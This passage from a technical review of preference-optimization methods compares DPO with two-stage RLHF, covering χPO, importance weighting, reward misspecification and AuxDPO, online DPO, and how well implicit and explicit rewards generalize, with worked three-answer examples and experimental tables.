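Here R is the range of the true reward, V bounds differences in implicit reward, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Because the bound depends on C(π′), the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the model can also represent policies that the data cover badly. The corresponding bound for DPO depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model can represent. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels, pairs drawn from the reference model, and a model that can represent the optimal policy. The best β also depends on C(π′),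 which developers do not know.

An example from Huang and colleagues distinguishes errors that a better loss can prevent from those it cannot. A sound answer has a true reward of ½ and a reference probability of ½. Two rare answers each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is bad, with a reward of 0, but the model has no information about which is which. A common bad answer has the remaining probability. In about 13% of datasets with n = 100 pairs, neither rare answer appears. The labels then fit either assignment of rewards to the rare answers equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one.

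The table shows the resulting policies for n = 100, assuming it does.

| Policy | Sound answer | Rare bad answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.22 (its best) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

No loss can identify the excellent answer from this dataset, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from the bad one. But the data show that the sound answer is better than the common bad one, and a policy that always gave the sound answer would earn 0.5. DPO at β = 0.1 earns less than this because it puts 60% of its probability on a guess. A larger β lowers that probability but also weakens what the policy learns from good evidence. χPO makes the same wrong guess about the reward but puts only 3% of its probability on it. At β = 0.1, DPO also lowers the probability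 of every answer in the data, a displacement caused by bad extrapolation.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR summarization with Pythia 1B. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
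| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. A poor choice of β or too much training harms χPO far less than DPO, though χPO still drops to 48% after four epochs. Part of the contrast at β = 0.005 arises because the same β gives a much stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO.

### Reweighting the pairs

Nguyen and colleagues kept DPO's reward formula and changed how much each pair counts. Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Their version multiplies the loss on each pair by

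w = [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] · [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

If both answers have become twice as likely as under the reference model, the pair counts four times as much. If both have become half as likely, it counts a quarter as much. On average, this reproduces the loss on pairs sampled from the current policy, provided that the reference model can give every answer the policy gives. A few pairs can get enormous weights, so Nguyen and colleagues cap w. (Their printed formula takes the larger of w and the cap, but the method they describe requires the smaller.)

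They trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR for two epochs and used one gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. This removed the mismatch between labelers and judge in the earlier DPO experiments, but DPO still overoptimized. At β = 0.01, its performance peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined, as did that of versions with a length penalty or an added imitation term. The weighted version and χPO did not decline this way, and the weighted policy settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats.

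On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as judge, the weighted version won 74.0% of comparisons with the preferred answers, while DPO won 71.1% and χPO won 67.2%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, χPO scored highest at 6.85%, followed by the weighted version at 6.33% and DPO at 5.81%. These gains over DPO are small, and both sets of runs lasted only one epoch at β = 0.05, where overoptimization is milder.

The weighting works largely as an automatic form of early stopping. As labeled answers become less likely, their weights shrink, so they affect training less. In the last row of the three-answer table, A and B each have 1/80 of their reference probability, so any new label on them would get 1/6,400 of its usual weight. This keeps those pairs from making a drifting policy drift further, but it doesn't reverse the drift. Reweighting also provides no information about C, since C appears in no pair.

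### Where the data have to change

χPO and importance sampling limit how much a policy stakes on answers without labels. Finding out whether those answers are good requires labels on them. Biased labels are likewise beyond the reach of either method, because both fit the same labels as DPO.

Cyclic preferences also limit what a better loss can do. When a group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, there may be no best answer, and a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, data that covers only that policy's answers well is not enough to learn it. The data must also cover the answers that might beat it.

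In the refusal experiment, changing either the loss or the data helped. Razin and colleagues added an imitation term to DPO that directly raises the probability of preferred answers, and this prevented the drop in refusals. However, Huang and colleagues prove that this term can fail when coverage is poor. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two compliant answers, which give little information about whether to refuse. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate.

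## Three answers and one parameter: when the model cannot represent the true reward

If no setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true reward, DPO can produce a policy worse than the reference model, even with unlimited correct labels on every pair of answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with one prompt, three answers and a policy that has one adjustable parameter.

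### A policy that cannot fit all three comparisons

Answers 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so answer 2 is best. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 the policy equals the reference model, which gives each answer a probability of one third, and the expected true reward is 1. Raising θ favors answer 1 over answer 2, and lowering it does the reverse.

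Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards of answers 1, 2 and 3 are βθ, −βθ and 0. Answer 1's lead over answer 3 therefore always equals answer 3's lead over answer 2. A policy that ranks answer 1 above answer 3 must also rank answer 3 above answer 2, although people prefer answer 2 to answer 3 in 88% of comparisons.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. People prefer answer 1 in 73% of them, because σ(1) = 0.73, and DPO fits this by setting βθ = 1, or θ = 1/β. At β = 10, θ is 0.1. The weights e^0.1, e^(−0.1) and 1 are then 1.105, 0.905 and 1, which add up to 3.010, so the probabilities are 0.3672, 0.3006 and 0.3322. Answer 2, the best one, is now the least likely. The expected true reward is 0.3672 + 2 × 0.3006 = 0.968.

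RLHF with the true reward moves θ the other way. Near θ = 0, the expected true reward is about 1 − θ/3 and the KL divergence is about θ²/3. The penalized objective is then 1 − θ/3 − βθ²/3, which is largest at θ = −1/(2β). At β = 10, θ is −0.05, the probabilities are 0.317, 0.350 and 0.333, and the expected true reward is 1.017. RLHF with the true reward can never have a lower expected reward than the reference model, because it can always keep the reference model, which incurs no KL penalty.

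Solving both problems exactly at other penalty weights gives the following results.

| β | θ, DPO | Expected true reward, DPO | θ, RLHF | Expected true reward, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.97 | −0.05 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | −1.0 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | −20 | 2.00 |

At β = 0.1, DPO almost always gives answer 1, the second best, while RLHF almost always gives the best one. DPO's reward is back at the reference model's level only because answer 1's reward happens to equal the average of the three.

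### Projection onto the rewards a policy can express

Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its settings matches the process that produced the data. Gopalan and colleagues prove what DPO does in that case. Let p* be the true chance that one answer beats another, p_r the chance implied by a reward r, and n the number of times people compared the two. With unlimited labels, DPO picks, from all the implicit rewards its policy can express, the one that minimizes

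Σ n · KL(p* ‖ p_r),

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. The proof is short. The average logistic loss on a pair equals this KL divergence plus the randomness (entropy) of the labels themselves, which the policy cannot change.

Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards its policy can express. If the true reward is in that set, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, DPO must trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts determine which pairs it fits less accurately.

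The derivative of the loss at θ = 0 is zero when n₁₃ = 1.65 n₂₃ + 2 n₁₂, where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between answers i and j. If n₁₂ and n₂₃ are equal, DPO moves in the wrong direction once n₁₃ is more than about 3.65 times either one.

Gopalan and colleagues simulated training on both sides of this line, with results that correspond to β = 1. With 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and five of each of the other two pairs, DPO set θ to 0.40, and the expected true reward fell to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO set θ to −0.43, and the reward rose to 1.17. IPO also moved θ in the wrong direction on the unbalanced data, but only to 0.10, so the reward fell less, to 0.969.

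An accuracy test on pairs drawn in the same proportions would miss the problem. In the unbalanced run, the implicit reward correctly ranks answers 1 and 3, the pair that makes up 83% of the data, but it ranks the other two pairs wrongly.

The reference model gives every answer a probability of one third, which satisfies the global coverage condition that Song and colleagues proved DPO needs. Poor coverage therefore does not cause the failure, and the example shows that global coverage is not sufficient when the policy cannot represent the optimum.

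Comparing all pairs equally often does not always fix the problem either. Suppose the reference model starts at θ = 2 instead of 0, so that 87% of its responses are answer 1 and less than 2% are answer 2. With β = 1 and equal counts, DPO lowers θ to about 1.57. This raises the probability of answer 2 relative to answer 1, but most of the probability that answer 1 loses goes to answer 3, the worst answer. The expected true reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. RLHF with the true reward would have raised θ.

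All the labels in these examples come from the true reward, so the decline is an estimation failure rather than the exploitation of a faulty label or score. Like every policy, the finished policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, which here is a bad proxy for the true reward. The error arose from fitting the implicit reward, not from searching for answers that score too well.

Training also differs from the summarization experiments, where quality rose before it fell and stopping at the right moment would have preserved an improvement. At β = 10, with nearly all comparisons between answers 1 and 3, the true reward falls from the first update as θ climbs from 0 to 0.1. Early stopping limits the loss but never produces an improvement, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't change this.

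### AuxDPO and its extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues base their remedy on how RLHF behaves when the penalty is strong. In the three-answer example, the optimal θ is then about (r₁ − r₂)/(2β) for any rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. Answer 3's reward does not appear because a small change in θ moves probability between answers 1 and 2 and barely affects answer 3. Many different rewards therefore lead RLHF to the same policy, and the policy can always express one of them.

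For the true rewards (1, 2, 0), the expressible rewards are (−½, ½, 0). The difference, (1½, 1½, 0), raises the rewards of answers 1 and 2 equally, so it does not change the θ that RLHF finds.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number δ to each answer's implicit reward and restricts these numbers to changes that would not move the RLHF optimum. In the example, δ must be the same for answers 1 and 2. With βθ = −½ and δ = (1½, 1½, 0), the total rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so every comparison fits exactly, and fitting one pair no longer worsens the fit to another. After training, developers discard δ and keep the policy. In the unbalanced simulation, AuxDPO set θ to −0.50 and reached an expected true reward of 1.199.

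The method still depends on which pairs people compare. If they had compared only answers 1 and 3, any θ could fit the data with a suitable δ. Comparisons of answers 1 and 2 alone would determine θ, because δ is the same for both and cancels.

The simulation also shows that the strong-penalty formula is inaccurate at β = 1. AuxDPO's θ = −0.50 agrees with the formula, but the exact RLHF optimum is about −1.0, with an expected true reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moved θ in the right direction, but only about half as far as RLHF would have.

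Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, and RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. They trained the models either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO improved ranking accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve comparisons, but IPO beat AuxDPO in one.

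They also had Llama-3.1-8B answer the exam questions itself:

| Training | Accuracy after UltraFeedback | Accuracy after exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

These gains are large, but they probably do not come from the mechanism in the three-answer example. The theory requires the auxiliary numbers δ, each multiplied by the reference model's gradient for its answer, to sum to zero. With eight billion parameters and a handful of answers in a batch, the gradients are almost always linearly independent, so the only exact solution is δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace this requirement with a penalty and deliberately keep δ away from zero. The learned values of δ therefore violate the requirement to some degree.

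Those numbers may help in another way, for instance by absorbing part of an unusual label that the policy would otherwise have to fit. One result does agree with the theory. AuxDPO kept a clear lead over DPO when training changed only the last layers or a small add-on module, which reduces the range of rewards the policy can express. Varying how often each kind of pair appeared in the language-model data would have tested the projection result directly, but the experiments did not do this.

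### When the reward model has limits too

RLHF did well in the three-answer example because it received the true reward. A real reward model has its own limits. Shi and colleagues analyze what happens with unlimited data and exact optimization when the reward model, the policy, or both cannot represent what they should. They score each method by the penalized objective under the true reward.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Outcome |
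|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

Their example of an inadequate policy is essentially the same one-parameter family, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Answers 1 and 2 are equally good, but the policy can make answer 3 less likely only by favoring one of them over the other. DPO stays at the reference model because favoring either one contradicts the labels. RLHF favors one if doing so raises its penalized objective. At β = 0.1, a policy with θ = 1 gives the three answers probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and its objective is 0.729, compared with 0.667 for the reference model. For a version with higher rewards, Shi and colleagues prove that collecting new labels on the policy's current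 answers does not help DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to RLHF.

DPO instead does better than RLHF when the reward model has the one-parameter limitation and the policy can represent any distribution. The best available reward model then gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy at the reference model. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, and at β = 1 it reaches the true optimum, which lowers the probability of answer 3 from 33% to 16%.

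If the reward model has the same limitation as the policy, two-stage RLHF loses its advantage over DPO. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a reward model that could only give scores of the form (c, −c, 0) would learn c = 1 from comparisons of answers 1 and 3. Reinforcement learning would then set θ to 1/β, as DPO does. Reinforcement learning therefore gives a better result than DPO only when the reward model can express more than the policy can.

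Fresh labels can help in this case. Shi and colleagues give three answers rewards of 24, 12 and 0, set β to 1, and limit θ to between −2 and 2. With pairs sampled from the reference model, both DPO and RLHF give the best answer about 59% of the time. With pairs sampled from the current policy, DPO moves θ to its limit and gives the best answer 87% of the time. As the best answer becomes more common, pairs that contain it appear more often and get more weight in the projection.

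When the reward model and the policy are limited in different ways, a more expressive reward model can even be a disadvantage. In one construction, the reward model doubles the true scores, so RLHF pushes the policy further than it should. RLHF's penalized objective ends up lower than DPO's, but only by about five millionths. The construction proves that DPO can outperform RLHF in this setting, but it doesn't show whether the difference would ever matter.

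### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues checked the four cases on GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 774 million parameters. They used a reward model for harmlessness as the true reward and took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They ran every setting three times.

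RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which the paper attributes to the reward model being weaker than the policy. When neither was weak, RLHF gained a clear advantage as the true rewards grew from 0.4 to 4 times their original size. The paper's theory links that advantage to training dynamics, since both methods have the same optimum in this case.

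The methods in these runs differ from their usual forms. DPO trained on fresh answers from the current policy and used the exact preference probabilities implied by the true reward. For RLHF, Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a regression that fits differences in implicit reward to differences in the reward model's scores on fresh answers. The results support the table's ordering but do not compare ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset with PPO.

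The weak-reward test also changes the source of the training labels, not just the reward model's capacity. Shi and colleagues trained the weak reward model on the safety labels of a fixed dataset, while DPO used preferences taken directly from the model that defined the true reward. If those labels did not match the true reward, RLHF would be at a disadvantage even with a reward model of unlimited capacity.

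They point to larger published studies that fit their predictions, and attribute DPO's win over PPO in one of them, Rafailov and colleagues' original sentiment experiment, to a weak reward model. That explanation is incomplete, because PPO also lost when it used the true reward.

### From three answers to a language model

In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk from April 2025, Gopalan argues that real models face the same problem. A reward function has to score every possible answer to every possible prompt, and even a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters cannot express all such functions. This is true, but it does not show that the particular reward behind human preferences is far from anything the model can express. The distance matters because Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's penalized objective is below the best possible value by at most the largest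 error in the difference in implicit reward between any two answers. If a policy can closely match all the true differences, misspecification lowers the objective only slightly.

A policy may struggle more than a reward model of the same size because the reward model scores a finished answer, whereas the policy has to choose each token in light of everything that might follow. Shi and colleagues give the formula for the value of an unfinished answer. If two continuations are equally likely under the reference model and lead to rewards of 0 and 2, the value at β = 1 is log((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43. The optimal policy has to encode such values at every step, and they depend on the reference model as well as the reward. This suggests that it may be common for the reward model to be adequate when the policy is not, in which case RLHF has the advantage.

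In the three-answer example, one parameter has to fit two independent reward differences. A language model with billions of parameters trains on perhaps 100,000 pairs, each with its own answers, and can often fit nearly all of them without sacrificing one for another. Conflicts are more likely on answers outside the data, but missing labels also cause errors there, and these are hard to tell apart from errors caused by misspecification. Adding labels for those answers would separate the two, because it corrects errors from missing data but not errors the policy cannot avoid. Trade-offs between training pairs become more plausible when developers train only a small part of the network.

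The general theory is also limited because it assumes a strong penalty. Gopalan and colleagues treat implicit rewards as linear in the parameters, which is accurate only while the policy stays close to the reference model. In the three-answer example at β = 10, DPO's policy is about 0.003 nats from the reference model. In the summarization experiments with HyPO and importance sampling, the distances were roughly 30 to 70 nats. The projection result and the failure in the three-answer example hold at any β, but the argument for AuxDPO depends on the linear approximation.

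A direct test would keep the prompts, the answers and a gold reward model fixed and vary only how often each kind of pair appears. If the policy can represent the gold reward, these frequencies should stop mattering once there are enough labels. If the gold score of DPO's answers still depended on the frequencies however many labels the researchers added, misspecification would be the likely cause.

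## One checkpoint and one dataset, trained as a reward model and as a policy

Two-stage RLHF and DPO naturally give different results when the reward model and the policy can express different rewards. They also gave different results in a summarization experiment by Swamy and colleagues, in which both methods started from the same network and learned from the same preference pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the results should match in this case under ideal conditions.

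### Why a reward model should add nothing

A reward model learns about human preferences only from its training pairs. Answers sampled from the policy add no information about those preferences, because no person judges them. Processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any, a general result in information theory called the data-processing inequality.

The first theorem of Swamy and colleagues leaves out the reference model and treats log π(y | x) as the policy's reward for an answer. It assumes that reward models and policies can express the same reward functions. The first stage of RLHF picks the function f with the lowest logistic loss on the pairs. Direct training minimizes the same loss over the same functions, so it also finds f, written as log π̂ for some policy π̂. In the second stage of RLHF, reinforcement learning maximizes the expected value of f plus the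 policy's entropy, a bonus for randomness that replaces the KL penalty. The best policy is proportional to e^f, which equals π̂, so the second stage returns the same policy as direct training.

The theorem for DPO adds the reference model and assumes the policy network can represent the optimum, but the argument is the same. Both results hold whichever answers the pairs cover, although the two methods may still reach different solutions when coverage is poor.

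### Twenty-five new summaries per prompt

Swamy and colleagues ran their experiment on the TL;DR data with Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They started from a checkpoint trained by imitation to summarize, and used ordinary DPO to train one policy from it for one epoch on about 93,000 human-labeled pairs. They also trained a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same pairs.

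Next they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the checkpoint and ranked them with the reward model. They trained a second policy with DPO on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked summaries for each prompt. They trained both policies with the same loss, settings and number of updates. The researchers call the second procedure online DPO, although they drew all the samples before training began rather than from the policy as it changed.

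GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 held-out posts. The online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline policy's, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had only a fraction of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, and it helped more than a second epoch on the human pairs.

Online DPO also improved a score that combines the policy's fit to the human labels with its closeness to the reference model. That score does not use GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's preferences do not explain the result.

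### Candidate explanations

A policy may learn more from its own answers than from those of other models. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on these answers come from a reward model trained only on the original pairs. In principle, one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling, so new information can't explain the difference. But a policy that gets a limited number of updates could still learn faster from mistakes it makes itself.

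Another possible explanation is that DPO only weakly keeps the policy close to the reference model. But Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO and it still fell short of PPO, so a missing penalty can't fully explain the gap. Swamy and colleagues add that both of their policies used the same regularizer. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss approximates a KL penalty only while the pairs come from the current policy. The online pairs met this condition at the start of training, but the human-labeled pairs did not because their summaries came from several different policies.

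Online training might also be an easier optimization problem. Redundant labels might help in the same way that extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier, even if the original squares already determined the solution. To check this, the researchers nearly tripled the online training set by adding the prompts from the imitation dataset, but the win rate barely changed.

A reward model might make better use of varied data than a policy does. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which both summaries in every pair came from the imitation checkpoint and GPT-4o chose the winner. One round of online DPO still improved the finished DPO policy. But when online DPO started from the checkpoint, it now only matched offline DPO. They expected this, because the reward model was relabeling the kind of summary that GPT-4o had already labeled. The result also suggests that part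 of the original gap came from which summaries the pairs contained.

### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on problems in computer science where checking a solution is easier than finding one. If a fairly simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, a network might learn the rule from limited data even though writing a good summary is complicated. Reinforcement learning then has to find the best policy for that rule. In effect, two-stage RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies.

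The explanation rests on the assumption that neural networks need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Under that assumption, it is consistent with the theorems, which don't cover how much data it takes to find the right function. Swamy and colleagues also prove that DPO would reach the same solution as RLHF if it could restrict its search to the same policies. The only way they know to impose that restriction is to train a reward model first.

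As evidence that judging summaries is simple, they report that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and that larger ones did no better.

They then tried to remove the difference in difficulty. In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Online DPO improved the win rate of the offline policy by about one point at most. In another, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. Computing this reward requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can easily write the best answer. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

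Both results agree with the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. With two-word answers, the data can cover much more of what a policy might write, so extrapolation errors should matter less. With ROUGE-L, the reward model doesn't have access to the human summary for a new prompt, so it may score summaries inaccurately. Any theory that attributes the online gains to an accurate reward model would predict this second result.

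### Implicit and explicit rewards as judges

If judging answers is easier to learn than writing them, a reward model should rank answers better than a policy's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues trained three models from the same checkpoint on the same preference pairs: a reward model, a DPO policy, and a policy trained and scored without a reference model. On held-out pairs, the reward model gave the human labels the highest likelihood, and DPO's implicit reward gave them the lowest.

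Each judge then picked the best of N summaries. As N grew, the win rates of the chosen summaries settled into the same order. DPO's implicit reward improved the DPO policy's own output, though less than the reward model did. This improvement is possible because the policy is optimal for its implicit reward only under the KL penalty, and choosing the sample with the highest implicit reward moves further from the reference model than the penalty allowed.

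Some of the difference may come from the training settings. The reward model's learning rate was ten times that of the other two judges. The researchers chose the lower rate for those two because it made DPO policies perform better.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned the reward model and the policy separately. They trained both from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on three preference datasets, with three runs of each combination. They then tested how accurately each one ranked held-out pairs from its own training dataset and pairs from five other datasets. The two were about equally accurate on the held-out pairs, with the reward model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the reward model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, by an average of 3 percentage points and at most 7.

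With Gemma-7B and Anthropic's dialogue data, the implicit reward was more accurate than the reward model on pairs from that dataset, at 75.3% compared with 71.7%. On the other datasets it was less accurate on average, at 66.3% compared with 68.3%.

Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately. To change the prompts, they tested models trained on summaries of Reddit posts on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they tested models trained on UltraFeedback on new answers from Llama-3-8B models to prompts of the same kind. The reward model did better than the policy under both changes.

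When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how it generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward function. These results partly answer that question. Their early results suggested that DPO policies generalized about as well as PPO policies, which is compatible with the findings here because implicit-reward accuracy poorly predicts the quality of a policy's answers.

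### Sensitivity to wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to how the two scores are computed. A reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the finished answer, a vector that captures much of the answer's meaning. The implicit reward instead adds up log-probabilities for the particular tokens in the answer.

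The difference shows in what one update does to an answer outside the data. In a simplified setting where the representations stay fixed, the reward model's score for the new answer changes in proportion to

⟨h_new, h_w − h_l⟩,

where h_new, h_w and h_l are the representations of the new answer, the preferred answer and the other one. A paraphrase of the preferred answer has a similar representation, so its score rises too. The corresponding formula for the implicit reward also depends on which tokens the answers share. If the paraphrase uses different tokens, its implicit reward can fall, because alternative next tokens compete for probability.

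The effect is easiest to see with one-token answers. Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" changes only the output vectors of those two tokens. The ratio between the probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" is the same as under the reference model, so their implicit rewards remain tied. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% no matter how long training lasts. A reward model can rank the unseen tokens correctly if their representations separate agreement from disagreement.

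To test this without fixing the representations, the researchers trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. They used four fixed replies of each kind, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". The reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these perfectly. The researchers then reworded the replies, for instance as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The test is extreme because the models had so few phrases to learn from.

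Results on larger datasets were more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat, or on RewardMATH, a set of math problems. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
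| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The reward model handled changes of wording better, but the implicit reward did as well or better on new subjects. However, on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which also consists of mathematics and code, Lin and colleagues found that a Gemma-2B reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. The advantage of implicit rewards on new subjects is therefore uncertain.

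Razin and colleagues also dispute the explanation that implicit rewards rank answers poorly because the policy has to learn to write good ones. They prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ and β both at 0.1, that limit is about 2.7. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the policy can rank answers perfectly and still give a correct one less than three times in a billion.

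One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the reward model 98.0%. The policy used to compute the implicit reward produced no valid routes when it had to generate them itself.

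This undercuts part of the explanation by Swamy and colleagues, who attributed both the implicit reward's lower accuracy and the policy's lower win rate to the difficulty of writing. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may still explain the lower win rate.

### Learning future value token by token

A policy may also need more data than a reward model because it has to choose each token in light of what might follow. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy's probability for a token as the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(q/β), then rescaled. For the last token, q is the reward. For every earlier token,

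q = β log E[e^(q′/β)],

where q′ is the value of the next token and the average runs over the reference model's choices.

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it gives the correct date and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. The reference model gives the correct date 90% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after another. The first opening has a value of log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93 and the second log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16. The optimal policy therefore raises the odds of the first opening over the second by a factor of 2.2. A reward model only has to learn to check the date, while the policy also has to learn the value of every opening.

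Rewards and policies match one to one, but Swamy and colleagues point out that computing the values from the reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, while computing the policy from the values takes only an exponential and a rescaling. DPO has to learn the values directly from the preference pairs.

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which this requires extra data. Each answer has two tokens, and d features describe each token. The reward depends on k features of the first token and on one feature of the second, which also reflects the first token. A reward model takes both tokens as input, so it can use the second token's feature directly and needs only k nonzero weights for the first token. The policy must choose the first token before the second exists. Its weights must therefore include the expected contribution of the second token, which can involve all d features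 of the first.

The error here is the mean squared error in the estimated reward difference between the two answers in each of n labeled pairs. For a reward estimator that allows at most k of its d weights to be nonzero, this error is at most of order k log d / n. For DPO, it is of order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs for the same accuracy, ignoring constants.

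The advantage is probably smaller in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which effective reward models used 4.2 to 7.5% of their features. With 4,096 features, a common size for hidden representations, the same formula gives an advantage over DPO of only 1.6 to 2.9 times.

The sparse estimator is also hard to compute, because it may have to search through many combinations of features. A practical alternative penalizes the total size of the weights, but its guarantee is only of order √(k log d / n). With d = 1,000 and k = 10, this is better than d/n only with fewer than about 14,500 pairs, while the proof that DPO can do no better than d/n requires millions of pairs. The theorem therefore does not establish an advantage for the practical estimator. Razin and colleagues also object that the construction uses an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method designed for one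 reward.

Shi and colleagues also used ordinary training to compare GPT-2-large as a reward model and as a policy, with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. The reward model was more accurate than the policy's implicit reward when data was scarce. This supports the general claim about data, but it does not show that sparsity was the reason.

### Two proxies from the same labels

The effects of Goodhart's law depend on which answers a proxy overrates, and the same labels can produce two proxies with different errors. In the paraphrase test, the reward model ranked every pair correctly and the implicit reward almost none, so they disagreed on about 98% of the pairs. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate than the reward model on mathematics and code, so they must have disagreed on at least a tenth of those pairs on average. One can therefore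 infer little about a DPO policy from a good test result for a reward model trained on the same data.

The choice of proxy also affects later training if the proxy labels new answers. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback and then ran two further rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight answers per prompt, either the reward model or the implicit reward was used to pick the best and the worst, and the policy was trained on that pair with DPO. The first DPO policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After the two further rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with the reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

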